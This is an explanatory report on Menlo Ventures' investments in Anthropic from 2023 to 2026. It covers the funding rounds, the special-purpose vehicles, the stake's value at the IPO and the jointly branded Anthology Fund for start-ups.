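# Menlo Ventures' Investments in Anthropic, 2023–2025

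## What did Menlo Ventures invest in Anthropic, and when?

Menlo Ventures is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. It buys shares in young private companies, mostly with other people's money, and aims to sell them later for much more. H. DuBose Montgomery founded it in 1976, according to the firm's *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026). Its earlier investments include Uber, Roku and the drug maker Gilead. Menlo bought shares in Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, in 2023. It led a much larger purchase in 2024 and bought again in March 2025. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. By then Menlo had invested more than $1 billion, according to an unnamed person whom Reuters cited in VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026).

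Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Delaware offers to companies with a stated social purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose with the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Stockholders can still make money, as Menlo's have, but they invest knowing that the directors may not consider profit alone.

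Most of the money Menlo invests comes from limited partners, investors such as pension funds and endowments. They commit money to a fund, and Menlo chooses the companies. The proceeds go back to the limited partners after Menlo takes its management fees and its share of the profit, called carried interest. The Washington State Investment Board is one of Menlo's oldest limited partners. In a presentation to the board, Menlo Ventures (2025) reported that Washington had paid $590 million into Menlo's older funds, up to the tenth, and had received $1,059 million back.

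A start-up raises such money in rounds, labeled Series A, B, C and so on, by creating new shares and selling them at an agreed price. The price implies a value for the whole company, called the post-money valuation when it includes the new cash. Each round also dilutes existing holders, meaning that the percentage they own falls. In March 2025, for example, investors paid $3.5 billion for new shares in Anthropic, which was valued at $61.5 billion after the sale, so they received about 5.7 percent of the company. A holder who had 1 percent beforehand and bought nothing would have ended up with about 0.94 percent.

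### The rounds

Anthropic published the size of every round below except the Series D. The $750 million figure for that round comes from the headline of The Information's *Anthropic to Raise $750 Million in Menlo Ventures-Led Deal*. The Series D valuation comes from *Menlo Ventures*, Everything Startups' profile of the firm, and is consistent with the figure of about $18 billion that Matt Murphy, the Menlo partner who led the investment, gave in an interview.

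| Round | Date | Lead investor | Round size | Valuation after the round | Menlo's role | Menlo's own amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series C | May 2023 | Spark Capital | $450 million | About $4.5 billion | Participant | Undisclosed |
| Series D | Agreed December 2023, closed April 2024 | Menlo Ventures | $750 million | $18.4 billion | Lead | Accounts range from over $500 million to $750 million |
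| Series E | March 2025 | Lightspeed Venture Partners | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Participant | Undisclosed |
| Series F | September 2025 | ICONIQ | $13 billion | $183 billion | Participant, by Menlo's account | Undisclosed |
| Series G | February 2026 | GIC and Coatue | $30 billion | $380 billion | Participant | Undisclosed |
| Series H | May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | $65 billion | $965 billion | Participant, by Menlo's account | Undisclosed |

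Published valuations of Anthropic at its Series C range from $4.1 billion to $5 billion, mostly because some include the money raised in the round and others don't. The low figure appeared in the headline of The Information's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*. According to ChainCatcher's *AI startup Anthropic completes $450 million Series C funding* (2023), insiders had described it in March 2023 as a pre-money valuation, which excludes the new cash. Adding the $450 million that Anthropic eventually raised gives $4.55 billion, close to the $4.5 billion that Reuters reported. The $5 billion figure, from a FindTube transcript of a Forbes video, appears to be rounded.

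Menlo has not published what it paid in each round. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investor Menlo Turns 50 and Raises $3 Billion*, citing Bloomberg, put the firm's total at $1 billion in June 2026, close to the later Reuters figure. If that total includes the Series D money, Menlo put between $250 million and $500 million into all the other rounds combined.

### Why Menlo backed a second model developer

Menlo had the chance to lead Anthropic's Series C but chose to take a smaller part in it. The deal did not meet the firm's usual standards, as Murphy explained on the podcast *The Peel* in October 2026, in an interview that appeared in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (2026). Menlo specialized in very young companies and in slightly older ones with $3 million to $10 million of annual revenue. Anthropic had no revenue and a price above $4 billion. That was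 too expensive for Menlo's early-stage fund, where even doubling the investment would have added little to the overall return. Its growth fund normally invested in companies with a product and sales to assess. Venture investors also tend to look for at least ten times their money, so a buyer at $4 billion had to imagine Anthropic being worth $40 billion, which Murphy recalled sounded crazy.

Other firms had stronger doubts. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and according to the Forbes video on FindTube, most traditional venture firms were afraid to spend billions on an apparent also-ran. Anthropic's earlier money had come largely from wealthy individuals, including Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

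Menlo answered the also-ran objection by arguing that the investment could pay off without Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. Murphy said the partners agreed in 2023 that Anthropic was at least the second-best company in its field, that its models scored well in evaluations, and that the market was enormous. He argued that a firm that wanted to be a leading AI investor had to own part of one of the top two model developers. In its anniversary post, Menlo Ventures similarly wrote that there was "room for another independent foundation model company" (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products). According to Recall's *Menlo Ventures’ Matt Murphy on why Anthropic is winning* (2026), a machine-made summary of a TechCrunch podcast, Murphy and his colleagues had thought market leadership might take ten years.

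The anniversary post also describes the stake as an anchor for Menlo's wider AI strategy, and one of the three parts of the strategy that the firm presented to Washington State was to "establish a major position in a foundational model." Murphy acknowledged that Menlo made the 2023 investment partly to improve its position later. The main aim was to lead the next round, and a firm that already held shares could earn the founders' trust by helping them recruit and meet customers.

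These accounts deserve some caution because Menlo's people gave them after the investment had succeeded, when the reasons that proved right are easiest to remember. Murphy praised the Anthropic team as the people who made ChatGPT, which is wrong because the founders had left OpenAI by 2021, well before its release. It is also unclear how much safety mattered in the original decision. In Recall's summary, Murphy called Anthropic's commitment to trust and safety a core part of the investment thesis, but he did not include it in the three points he gave *The Peel*. In the anniversary post's explanation of the 2023 purchase, the closest reference to safety is a phrase about the founders' "clarity of purpose."

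Menlo's plan to lead the next round soon succeeded. Murphy said that Menlo could see sales accelerating by September or October 2023, and that Anthropic's revenue for the year reportedly reached about $85 million. Amazon and Google had also become both investors and sales channels. Menlo signed a term sheet, the outline agreement for a round, in mid-December and completed the purchase in early April 2024. The deal was very large for Menlo, which had closed $1.35 billion of new funds in November 2023, according to *Menlo Ventures Raises $3 Billion for AI* (2026) by Cooley, its law firm. Menlo therefore raised much of the money through a special-purpose vehicle, a legal entity that pools investors' money for a single deal.

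### Was Anthropic "pre-product, pre-revenue"?

Menlo often says Anthropic was "pre-product, pre-revenue" when the firm first invested. Menlo Ventures' *Tripling Down on Anthropic* (2025) dates this to the Series C, which it describes as "pre-revenue and pre-launch in May 2023."

Taken literally, the claim about the launch is wrong. Anthropic (2025) dated Claude's launch to March 2023 in its Series F announcement, while Murphy remembers it as April. On either date, Claude was available before the Series C closed. In the Series C announcement, Anthropic promised improvements to "our API and chat products" (an API lets other companies' software use a model). Yasmin Razavi, the Spark partner who led the round, praised the response to Anthropic's products in the same announcement.

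Insiders were already describing the price in March, so Menlo may have decided to invest before the launch and paid after it. The description would then fit the time of the decision, but not the month Menlo gave.

Murphy's claim that Anthropic had no revenue when the product came out is better supported. Anthropic (2026) wrote on February 12, 2026 that it had earned its first dollar less than three years before, so the first sale came after mid-February 2023. Anthropic may have had some revenue by May, but probably not much. Menlo took the risk of investing before anyone knew whether customers would pay. Anthropic already had a product to sell by then, unless Menlo committed some weeks earlier than its own date suggests.

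### Series E and the case for buying again

Anthropic announced its $3.5 billion Series E on March 3, 2025. VentureBeat reported that Lightspeed supplied $1 billion of it, and Anthropic named Menlo among the other participants. Anthropic's valuation had more than tripled in about a year. Its annualized revenue, which projects a short period's sales over a full year, had far more than tripled, to roughly $1 billion at the start of 2025.

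Menlo explained what had changed mostly by pointing to this growth. In its post that day, it called the Series D period an "early ramp" and the Series E an "epic ramp." It wrote that thousands of developers and Fortune 500 companies could choose among models and kept standardizing on Anthropic's. It praised new features, including one that lets Claude operate a computer, and the distribution advantages Anthropic got from Amazon and Google. It also credited Anthropic with many "moats," or advantages that keep competitors out, and put the team first among them.

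In the post, Menlo put safety in a heading with Claude but described it as a quality of the product. Menlo wrote that businesses can trust Anthropic's models because they are built with Constitutional AI, a method of training a model against a written set of principles. Menlo did not mention the dangers of advanced AI that Anthropic was founded to study, or the company's status as a public benefit corporation.

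The two companies also differed on what the money would pay for. Anthropic planned to deepen its research in alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Menlo listed better enterprise applications, wider adoption, and larger teams to improve "model efficiency and safety." The post shows that Menlo thought the commercial argument was the one worth making in public. It is weak evidence of what Menlo's partners privately believe about AI risk, because an investor writing for founders and limited partners would naturally stress sales.

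### Has Menlo joined every round since?

In June 2026 Menlo Ventures wrote that it had led the Series D and "invested in every round since." Anthropic's announcements name Menlo as an investor in the Series E and Series G, but not in the Series F or the Series H, which Anthropic (2026) announced less than four weeks before Menlo made the claim. Everything Startups reports that Menlo invested in the Series F, but its wording is so close to Menlo's that it adds little evidence.

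The absence of Menlo's name from Anthropic's Series F and H announcements is weak evidence that it didn't invest. Anthropic listed only "significant investors" for those rounds and wrote that these "include" the firms named, which leaves room for smaller buyers. Salesforce Ventures is also missing from the Series F list, yet it wrote in *Anthropic’s $13B Series F* (2025) that it was "thrilled to be a part of" the round. Menlo's Series C investment is a better example. Anthropic's announcement of that round named Spark, Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures "and others." Menlo was one of the others, although Business2Community named it in a report on the round. The claim that Menlo invested in the Series F and H is therefore plausible, but it rests on Menlo's word.

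An investor can also join a round with only a small purchase. To keep its percentage of the company steady, it has to buy that same percentage of the new shares each time. Reuters put Menlo's holding at nearly 1.5 percent in November 2026. Anthropic raised $108 billion across the Series F, G and H, so keeping even that percentage steady would have cost Menlo about $1.6 billion. Menlo's reported total investment in Anthropic is only a little over $1 billion, and at least half of that went into the Series D. If those figures are right, Menlo bought well under its proportional share in the later rounds, and its percentage shrank.

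## How did Menlo pay for the 2024 round, and what is the stake worth?

Menlo could not pay for the Series D from its regular funds. Its main fund held $750 million, as much as the whole round, and Murphy said in the interview Huxiu translated that the fund could contribute at most $100 million. Menlo's limited partners offered another source of money. At the firm's annual investor meeting in November 2023, an Anthropic executive described where the technology was heading, and many people in the audience later asked whether they could invest alongside Menlo. They soon expressed interest in investing a total of $200 million to $300 million.

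Anthropic had no plan to raise money when Menlo made an unsolicited offer. Forbes reported in January 2024 that Anthropic had told interested investors it preferred to wait until the second half of the year. Menlo wanted to buy before that later round, which would be larger and come when Anthropic's revenue was higher. Anthropic got cash with little effort and settled the terms of money that Amazon and Google had already promised. One of its technical leaders told investors that leaving the fundraising to Menlo gave the team more time to code.

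In early January 2024, Menlo disclosed its special-purpose vehicle in a regulatory filing. It named the vehicle Menlo Inflection AI Partners after its Inflection growth funds (the AI company Inflection was not involved) and planned to raise $500 million. A source told Forbes that another $250 million would come from Menlo's own funds and from insiders. Those amounts add up to the entire $750 million round, but Forbes also expected other buyers. Spark and some other shareholders had pro rata rights, which let an investor buy enough of a new round to keep its percentage, and Anthropic had set aside some shares for employees. Either Menlo bought less than $750 million of shares, or the other buyers' shares were in addition to that amount.

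Some existing investors resented Menlo for jumping ahead of them. One complained to Anthropic and said "they apologized because they don't have time," according to OODA Loop's extract from the Forbes article.

Raising money for the SPV proved harder than Menlo expected. Anthropic did not let Menlo give limited partners any financial forecasts, so Menlo had to ask for money at an $18 billion valuation with a few pages of public product material and the previous year's revenue. Several large state pension funds said they could not responsibly invest on that basis. Murphy spent 30 to 45 days worrying that Menlo had promised too much. Three institutions eventually invested.

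### Why was the price $18.4 billion?

When The Information first reported the deal in December 2023, two of its sources valued Anthropic at $15 billion before the investment, and a third said the final price could top $18 billion. The $18.4 billion valuation includes new money, but adding Menlo's $750 million to $15 billion gives only $15.75 billion.

Amazon and Google probably account for most of the difference. Both had invested through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed terms, often at the next round. According to Best of AI's machine-generated summary of the Forbes article, $1.25 billion from Amazon and $500 million from Google would convert in the Menlo round. That brings the total to $17.5 billion and leaves $900 million unexplained. The noteholders may have converted at a discount, which would have made their shares worth more than the cash they had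 lent, or the starting price may have risen during the talks.

Anthropic might have got a higher valuation. OpenAI was reportedly discussing one of $100 billion, and the contrast led some people in Silicon Valley to wonder whether Anthropic was struggling to raise funds. In *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation*, Albergotti (2024) gave a different explanation, citing people familiar with the deal. Some earlier backers were entitled to extra shares if Anthropic's valuation passed certain thresholds. A higher price would have let Anthropic sell fewer shares to Menlo, but it might then have had to give more to those backers, diluting its founders and employees.

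Anthropic's $15 billion valuation was low compared with OpenAI's but high relative to its own revenue. In *VCs Are Acting Strangely in OpenAI and Anthropic Deals*, Efrati calculated that it was at least 75 times annualized revenue. *Inside the Funding Frenzy at Anthropic, One of A.I.’s Hottest Start-Ups*, OODA Loop's brief of a newspaper report from early 2024, gives monthly revenue of about $8 million, which would put the multiple above 150.

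Start-ups usually prefer a direct investment to an SPV because it is simpler. Anthropic accepted the SPV partly because Menlo had brought it many new customers, according to two of Albergotti's sources.

### Who takes the risk in an SPV?

The investors in an SPV bear most of the loss if its one company fails, while the firm that manages it shares in the profit if the company succeeds. Suppose limited partners put $100 million into an SPV whose manager takes 20 percent of any profit and charges no other fee. If the shares triple in value, the manager gets $40 million of the $200 million profit and the investors end up with $260 million. If the shares become worthless, the investors lose $100 million and the manager loses only what it invested itself.

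A regular fund protects its investors better because losses on one company reduce the manager's reward for gains on another. If the manager had made the same investment through a fund that also lost $100 million elsewhere, the fund's total profit would have been $100 million and the manager's share only $20 million.

Menlo has not published the terms of its SPVs, but it earns fees and carried interest on the 2024 deal, according to Best of AI. It also risked some of its own money, and Murphy told *The Peel* that losing state pension money would have had serious consequences for the firm. His fellow managing partner Shawn Carolan called the deal a "bet-the-firm moment," as reported in The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026).

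### What Washington State's pension money earned

Washington State invested in two Menlo SPVs, and its results appear in slides attached to the Washington State Investment Board's *Private Markets Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). In the slides, Menlo calls the vehicles both Inflection AI Partners I and II and "Anthropic SPVs I + II." By June 30, 2025, Washington had paid in $80 million and held a stake worth $128 million. That was 1.59 times its investment after fees and carried interest, or a return of about 49 percent a year. The gain was entirely unrealized because the SPVs had not yet distributed anything. Menlo warned that its performance figures were partly unaudited.

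Menlo did not tell the board when the second SPV was formed or what it bought. The SPV existed by June 2025, so the money Washington had paid in by then could not have bought shares in the Series F or later. The reported return suggests that most of Washington's money went in before the Series E of March 2025, an obvious candidate for the SPV's purchases. At 49 percent a year, an investment takes about 14 months to reach 1.59 times its starting value. Fourteen months before the end of June 2025 is roughly May 2024, a month after the Series D closed. If Washington had put a large part of the $80 million into the Series E, the same gain over a much shorter time would have meant a far higher annual return. The second SPV therefore either dates from around the Series D or took only a small part of Washington's money.

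Venture Capital Journal's undated item *‘Incredible demand’ for Menlo fund targeting Anthropic* may concern one of these vehicles. A source told the journal that Menlo had doubled the size of a co-investment vehicle for limited partners who wanted to own part of Anthropic "and other AI companies." If that was the second SPV, it may also hold shares in other companies.

Anthropic has since become warier of SPVs. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that the company had recently warned that many unauthorized SPVs were scams. Anthropic does not appear to have aimed the warning at Menlo, because it had agreed to Menlo's first SPV and set conditions for how the firm could market it, and The Next Web did not link the warning to either of Menlo's SPVs.

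### How much did Menlo put in?

Published accounts give the same total, about $1 billion, but divide it differently. The Next Web repeated the 2024 plan, with about $500 million from the SPV and $250 million from Menlo's own fund and insiders. A Reuters article carried by VCCircle described a $750 million SPV raised from limited partners. Murphy described a single SPV of more than $500 million that combined the limited partners' money with some from Menlo's main fund.

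Reuters may have treated the whole round as the SPV, or it may have added the two SPVs together. Its account and The Next Web's imply different owners for the shares. In Reuters' version, outside investors financed the entire Series D purchase, while in The Next Web's, a third of the money came from Menlo's funds and insiders, though limited partners had supplied most of the money in those funds. If The Next Web is right, Murphy's $100 million ceiling for the main fund means that at least $150 million came from other Menlo funds or insiders.

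### What is the stake worth?

In June 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Menlo's stake was worth about $14 billion, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's last private round had just valued the company at $965 billion. In November, investors bought 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Reuters then put Menlo's stake at more than $20 billion, while CNBC put it at about $25 billion at the IPO price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

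Converting these values into percentages requires a share count, either outstanding or fully diluted. The outstanding count covers shares that already exist, and the fully diluted count adds shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, such as those it owes through employee stock options. Reuters reported that at the first day's closing price of $97.17, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion on outstanding shares and $1.8 trillion fully diluted. Dividing by the price gives about 13.4 billion outstanding shares and 18.5 billion fully diluted shares.

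| Estimate | Value of Menlo's stake | Basis | Menlo's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, June 2026 | About $14 billion | $965 billion valuation | About 1.5 percent |
| Reuters, November 2026 | Over $20 billion | $1.5 trillion valuation | Nearly 1.5 percent, as reported |
| CNBC, November 2026 | About $25 billion | $83 a share | About 1.6 percent fully diluted, or 2.2 percent of outstanding shares |

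Reuters' November estimate of 1.5 percent is closer to CNBC's $25 billion than it first appears, because it works out to $22.5 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Reuters' estimate fits Bloomberg's June figure of $14 billion better. Excluding the money Anthropic raised in November, its fully diluted value at the IPO price was about 47 percent higher than in May, so a $14 billion stake would have grown to about $20.6 billion. For CNBC's figure to be right, Menlo would have to own more shares than Bloomberg's sources implied.

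If CNBC was right that Menlo held about 300 million shares, its stake was worth almost $34 billion at the first public trade, at $111.50 a share, and $24.7 billion when the stock closed at $81.91 on November 24. Both share prices come from Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

Menlo invested about $1 billion, and by the IPO the stake was worth 20 to 25 times that. Most of the gain belongs to the limited partners. On a profit of $24 billion, each percentage point of carried interest would be worth $240 million to Menlo, but the firm has not disclosed its rate.

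### Why is the percentage so small?

An investment of $750 million at a valuation of $18.4 billion buys 4.1 percent of a company. The new shares sold in the Series E, F, G and H would have reduced that to about 3.1 percent. Menlo also bought shares in other rounds, which should have raised its percentage. Yet its reported stake is nearly 1.5 percent, and even the most generous reading of CNBC's figure gives 2.2 percent.

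Convertible notes are the best-supported explanation. Amazon and Google had agreed to lend Anthropic billions more after the Series D, and each conversion would create shares without appearing as a lettered round. Best of AI lists a second Amazon note of up to $2.75 billion and two further Google investments of $750 million each. By the IPO, Amazon and Google together owned about 28.4 percent of Anthropic, according to Reuters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed an $80 billion accounting loss to the rising value of such notes, which he considered effectively converted already. The threshold terms that Albergotti described could have created more shares for early backers.

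Washington's results support this explanation. Anthropic's valuation rose 3.3 times between the Series D and the Series E, but Washington's money grew 1.59 times. Fees explain some of the gap. If Menlo took a fifth of the profit, the shares rose about 1.74 times. Because a company's valuation is its share price times its number of shares, the number of shares would have had to grow by roughly 90 percent. That would have cut a 4.1 percent stake to about 2.1 percent by March 2025. The later private rounds would have taken it to 1.7 percent and the IPO to about 1.6 percent, close to the reported figure. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Washington's SPVs held mostly Series D shares and that Menlo valued them at the Series E price.

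Menlo may also have bought less than $750 million of the Series D. For $500 million, it would have received 2.7 percent, which the later rounds alone would have reduced to 2 percent. Murphy's figure of "more than $500 million" is consistent with a smaller purchase, as is Forbes's expectation that some shares would go to Spark and to employees.

Shares issued to employees after the round must have diluted Menlo too, though it is harder to tell by how much. The fully diluted share count at the IPO was about 5 billion higher than the outstanding count, and employees' options and other stock awards would be part of that difference.

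### Has Menlo sold any shares?

There is no public report that Menlo has sold any Anthropic shares, and it almost certainly sold none in the IPO. The IPO raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic, according to Dina. That left about $1.9 billion for existing shareholders who sold. Novaknown reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of stock. Together, those sales account for essentially all of the $1.9 billion.

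Resale restrictions also limited what existing holders could do afterward. Anthropic's filing set the earliest dates when more of the restricted stock might become eligible for resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The headline of The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*, published after trading began, suggests that venture firms in general were keeping their shares.

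Murphy told CNBC that Menlo had delivered more than $1 billion in returns to each of more than five of its investors, which could be read to mean that Menlo had sold Anthropic shares. To pay those returns in cash from its Anthropic shares, Menlo would have had to sell at least $5 billion of them, a fifth of its stake by CNBC's estimate. He was more likely counting paper gains. In October he had said that three investors were each up by well over $1 billion, based on the price in Anthropic's latest private round. The higher IPO price could have raised a few more investors' gains above $1 billion without Menlo selling anything.

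## What is the Anthology Fund, and who gains from it?

Menlo and Anthropic launched the Anthology Fund, a joint program for start-ups, about three months after the Series D closed. Anthropic described it as a $100 million initiative "financed by Menlo" to support companies working with Anthropic's technology. Menlo's partners run the investment team. Anthropic supplies credits for using its models, technical advice and contact with its staff. Menlo adds help building a company and introductions to possible partners and customers, according to a press release AIwire (2024) carried that December.

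In the launch announcement of July 17, 2024, Menlo Ventures (2024) offered investments from $100,000 upward and named five areas of interest:

- AI infrastructure, such as developer tools that help people use Claude and other language models
- new applications in fields such as healthcare, law, finance and cybersecurity
- consumer products with language models at their core
- trust and safety tools
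- products with broad social benefits, such as education, job creation and accessibility

Menlo wanted the trust and safety tools to offer "scalable, profitable solutions for responsible AI deployment." That covers safety work a company can sell, but not research that would depend on donations.

Menlo Ventures' web page for the fund, *Powering AI Innovation*, says that start-ups do not have to use Anthropic's models, though Menlo assumed that the best developers would choose Claude anyway. The *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025) kept this policy but added that Menlo looked for "some key alignment with Anthropic." OpenRouter, one of the companies Menlo backed, offers a single interface to many language models, which makes it easier for customers to switch away from Claude.

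### Where does the $100 million come from?

In a footnote to its September 2025 presentation to Washington State, Menlo Ventures described Anthology as $100 million reserved from several Menlo funds. It is "not a standalone fund", which would usually be a separate legal entity with its own limited partners. Most of the money was to come from Menlo Ventures XVI and XVII. Menlo was still seeking commitments to Fund XVII at that meeting, so it had announced the $100 million before it finished raising the money it later assigned to the program.

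Menlo's limited partners pay for Anthology through their ordinary commitments. Neither Menlo nor Anthropic has announced that Anthropic will receive a share of the profit. Losses on Anthology investments would normally reduce Menlo's carried interest, as with other investments in a regular fund.

Menlo gave Washington State this plan for dividing the money:

| Stage | Money reserved | Planned investments | Size of each | Target ownership |
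|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed (often little more than the founders) | $20 million | 35–40 | $300,000–$1 million | 1–10 percent |
| Seed | $40 million | 7–10 | $2 million–$5 million | 15 percent |
| Series A and B | $40 million | 2–3 | $10 million–$15 million | 15 percent |

Most of the companies would get small amounts, while four-fifths of the money would go into 9 to 13 larger investments. The small investments let Menlo get to know a company before committing much. Menlo wrote in the August 2025 update that it usually aims to lead the next round after a small first investment. It had done the same with Anthropic.

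### What do the start-ups get?

Each company initially received $25,000 in credits for Anthropic's models, office space at Menlo, and regular sessions with Menlo's partners and Anthropic's developer relations team. By August 2025 the package had grown to $30,000 in Anthropic credits and $100,000 in credits for Amazon's cloud service. Menlo also told Washington State that companies got early access to Anthropic's product plans and "likely early versions of models."

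Contact with Anthropic's engineers may be worth more than the credits. At the first founders' event at Anthropic's headquarters, in spring 2025, staff explained how to build AI agents and use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and gave the founders early access to an unreleased product. Menlo Ventures' *Inside Anthology Day* (2025) quotes an unnamed founder who had been sending different kinds of request to different models without much luck. An Anthropic engineer's talk gave the founder the idea of using one model with different standing instructions for each kind of request.

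Menlo also advertises that founders can get more money from its larger funds "without having to formally fundraise." This saves founders time, but they may get less for their shares, because they cannot find out whether other investors would have paid more without approaching them.

### What does Menlo get?

At the launch, Menlo partner Tim Tully said that Anthology "represents more than investing" and was a chance to drive AI forward and improve lives. Menlo described the fund to its limited partners in more commercial terms, telling Washington State that it provided "proprietary deal flow" (investment opportunities that other firms do not see), early access to teams "who quickly become expensive seeds," a stronger AI brand, and a higher win rate when Menlo could use Anthropic's name.

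The two accounts are compatible, since a program can both help founders and help Menlo find them. Menlo has since publicly given some commercial reasons for the program. In April 2025 it wrote that one aim was to invest faster than its traditional fund model allowed. In a June 2026 press release, it credited Anthology with giving it early access to ideas, talented people and important infrastructure (Menlo Ventures, 2026).

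The public description is more misleading about the fund's structure. On the web page, Menlo calls Anthology "a $100 million fund created by Menlo Ventures and Anthropic." A founder could easily conclude that the two companies had set up a separate fund together, perhaps with money from both. Anthropic at least made clear in its launch statement that the money was Menlo's.

The Washington State Investment Board's committee discussed the arrangement before recommending a commitment of up to $175 million to Fund XVII. According to the board's minutes, Menlo and Anthropic help each other find investment opportunities and share information and networks. The advisory firm Albourne liked the fund's expansion into larger opportunities but recommended monitoring whether it stayed in line with Menlo's core strategy.

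### What does Anthropic get?

Anthropic gets potential customers at little cost. Credits of $25,000 to $30,000 for each of 60 companies come to between $1.5 million and $1.8 million at list prices, and running the models presumably costs Anthropic less than that. A start-up that uses free credits to build its product on Claude will have to pay once the credits run out, and its bill will grow with its sales. Anthology companies' spending on Claude is not public, so it is hard to say how well this works.

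Some of the investments may help Anthropic in other ways. In the August 2025 update, Menlo listed "companies with strategic benefit to Anthropic" as one of three kinds of investment it makes through the fund. It did not name the companies, but Mercor and Turing are plausible candidates because both help AI developers find experts to train models.

This category could create a conflict of interest. Menlo is investing its limited partners' money, and the start-up that helps Anthropic most may not be the one likely to earn those partners the most. Menlo's funds also own Anthropic shares, so the conflict is smaller than it would be at a firm that owned none.

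### Has the fund worked?

Menlo Ventures' *Unveiling the First Cohort of Anthology Fund-Backed AI Startups* (2024) introduced 18 companies, chosen from thousands of applications. Menlo reported more than 30 companies in August 2025, more than 45 that October, and more than 60 in June 2026.

By then the fund had deployed about $250 million, according to The Next Web, which gave no source. The Cryptonomist's *From $750M to $14B* (2026), an article produced with AI assistance, attributes the figure to an unnamed person with knowledge of the fund.

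Menlo has not explained how a $100 million fund could deploy $250 million. The $250 million probably includes later investments that Menlo made in Anthology companies with other money. For example, The Next Web reported that over the previous year Menlo had put $100 million into Wispr, whose dictation product Wispr Flow is in the Anthology portfolio. That investment would have used up the entire reserve, and it is more than six times the largest check in the September 2025 plan. Menlo may also have increased the reserve, which would be simpler than enlarging a separate fund.

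The average investment also suggests that the $250 million includes later rounds. The average is about $4 million per company, roughly twice the planned average, even though Menlo wrote in April 2025 that most Anthology investments started below $1.5 million.

Three Anthology companies had found buyers by June 2026. Microsoft bought Fintool, which makes AI software for financial analysis, and the coding company Cursor bought Graphite, which makes tools for software developers. Cisco announced in May that it intended to buy Astrix Security, which protects the credentials that software and AI agents use to access other systems.

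Cisco (2026) confirmed that its purchase of Astrix closed in the quarter ending July 25, but reports conflict on exactly when. Calcalist's *Cisco acquires AI security startup Astrix for $400 million* described the sale as complete when Cisco announced it, but on June 23 Menlo Ventures still listed it as only announced. If Menlo's listing was up to date, the sale closed between June 23 and July 25.

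The fund's returns from these sales are difficult to judge because Menlo has not published what it earned on any of them. Astrix had raised $85 million from all its investors, according to CRN's *Cisco To Acquire Astrix To Boost Identity Security For AI Agents*, so a $400 million price suggests a profit, but Menlo's share of it is unknown. Astrix was also founded in 2021, three years before the fund, so it is a poor test of whether Anthology finds companies unusually early.

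Menlo Ventures' *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* (2025) reported that Anthology companies were "nearly 2–3x" as likely as other companies to reach a later funding round in the same time. Menlo did not identify the other companies. It had also led some of the later rounds itself, so the figure partly measures its own willingness to keep investing.

### Goodfire

Goodfire is the clearest example of how Menlo uses the fund and of Anthropic's part in it. It works on mechanistic interpretability and sells Ember, a platform that lets customers examine and change what happens inside an AI model. Menlo and Lightspeed invested in its seed round in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) put Goodfire's initial raise at $7 million.

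Menlo then led the $50 million Series A that Goodfire announced in April 2025, and Menlo's Deedy Das took a board seat. Das wrote in Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) that the seed investment was one of Anthology's first and that Goodfire was the first company to "graduate" from the fund into a full Series A.

The seed investment clearly belongs to Anthology, but the Series A is less clear. The word "graduate" suggests Menlo paid for the later round with other money. But two days before Goodfire's announcement, Menlo wrote that it had just raised its first Anthology company to "a full $15 million investment." That company was almost certainly Goodfire, and $15 million is the top of the range Menlo later quoted to Washington State for Series A and B investments from the reserve.

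Menlo probably did not reach its 15 percent ownership target in that round alone. Its $15 million would have bought 15 percent only if Goodfire was worth $100 million after the round. At that valuation, the new investors together would have owned half the company, a share founders rarely give up in one round.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A with its own money. Das described this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Neither he nor Goodfire disclosed the amount. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable and steerable.

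Das's statement casts doubt on reports in Calcalist and CRN that Anthropic had invested in Astrix. Astrix joined Anthology in 2024, when, by Das's account, Anthropic had not yet bought shares in any other company. The two outlets may have assumed that Anthology's money came partly from Anthropic, or Anthropic may have invested in Astrix later.

Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation. Menlo took part again, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The investor list there does not name Anthropic, but it ends with "and others."

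### How much of the money goes to safety?

Judging by the companies Menlo has described, very little of the Anthology Fund supports AI safety work. Goodfire is the only one of the first 18 companies that clearly works on understanding or controlling AI models. A broader definition of safety could include Astrix and an unnamed company working on code security, which would bring the total to three, or 17 percent. The others sell products such as tax software, medical image analysis and a nutrition app.

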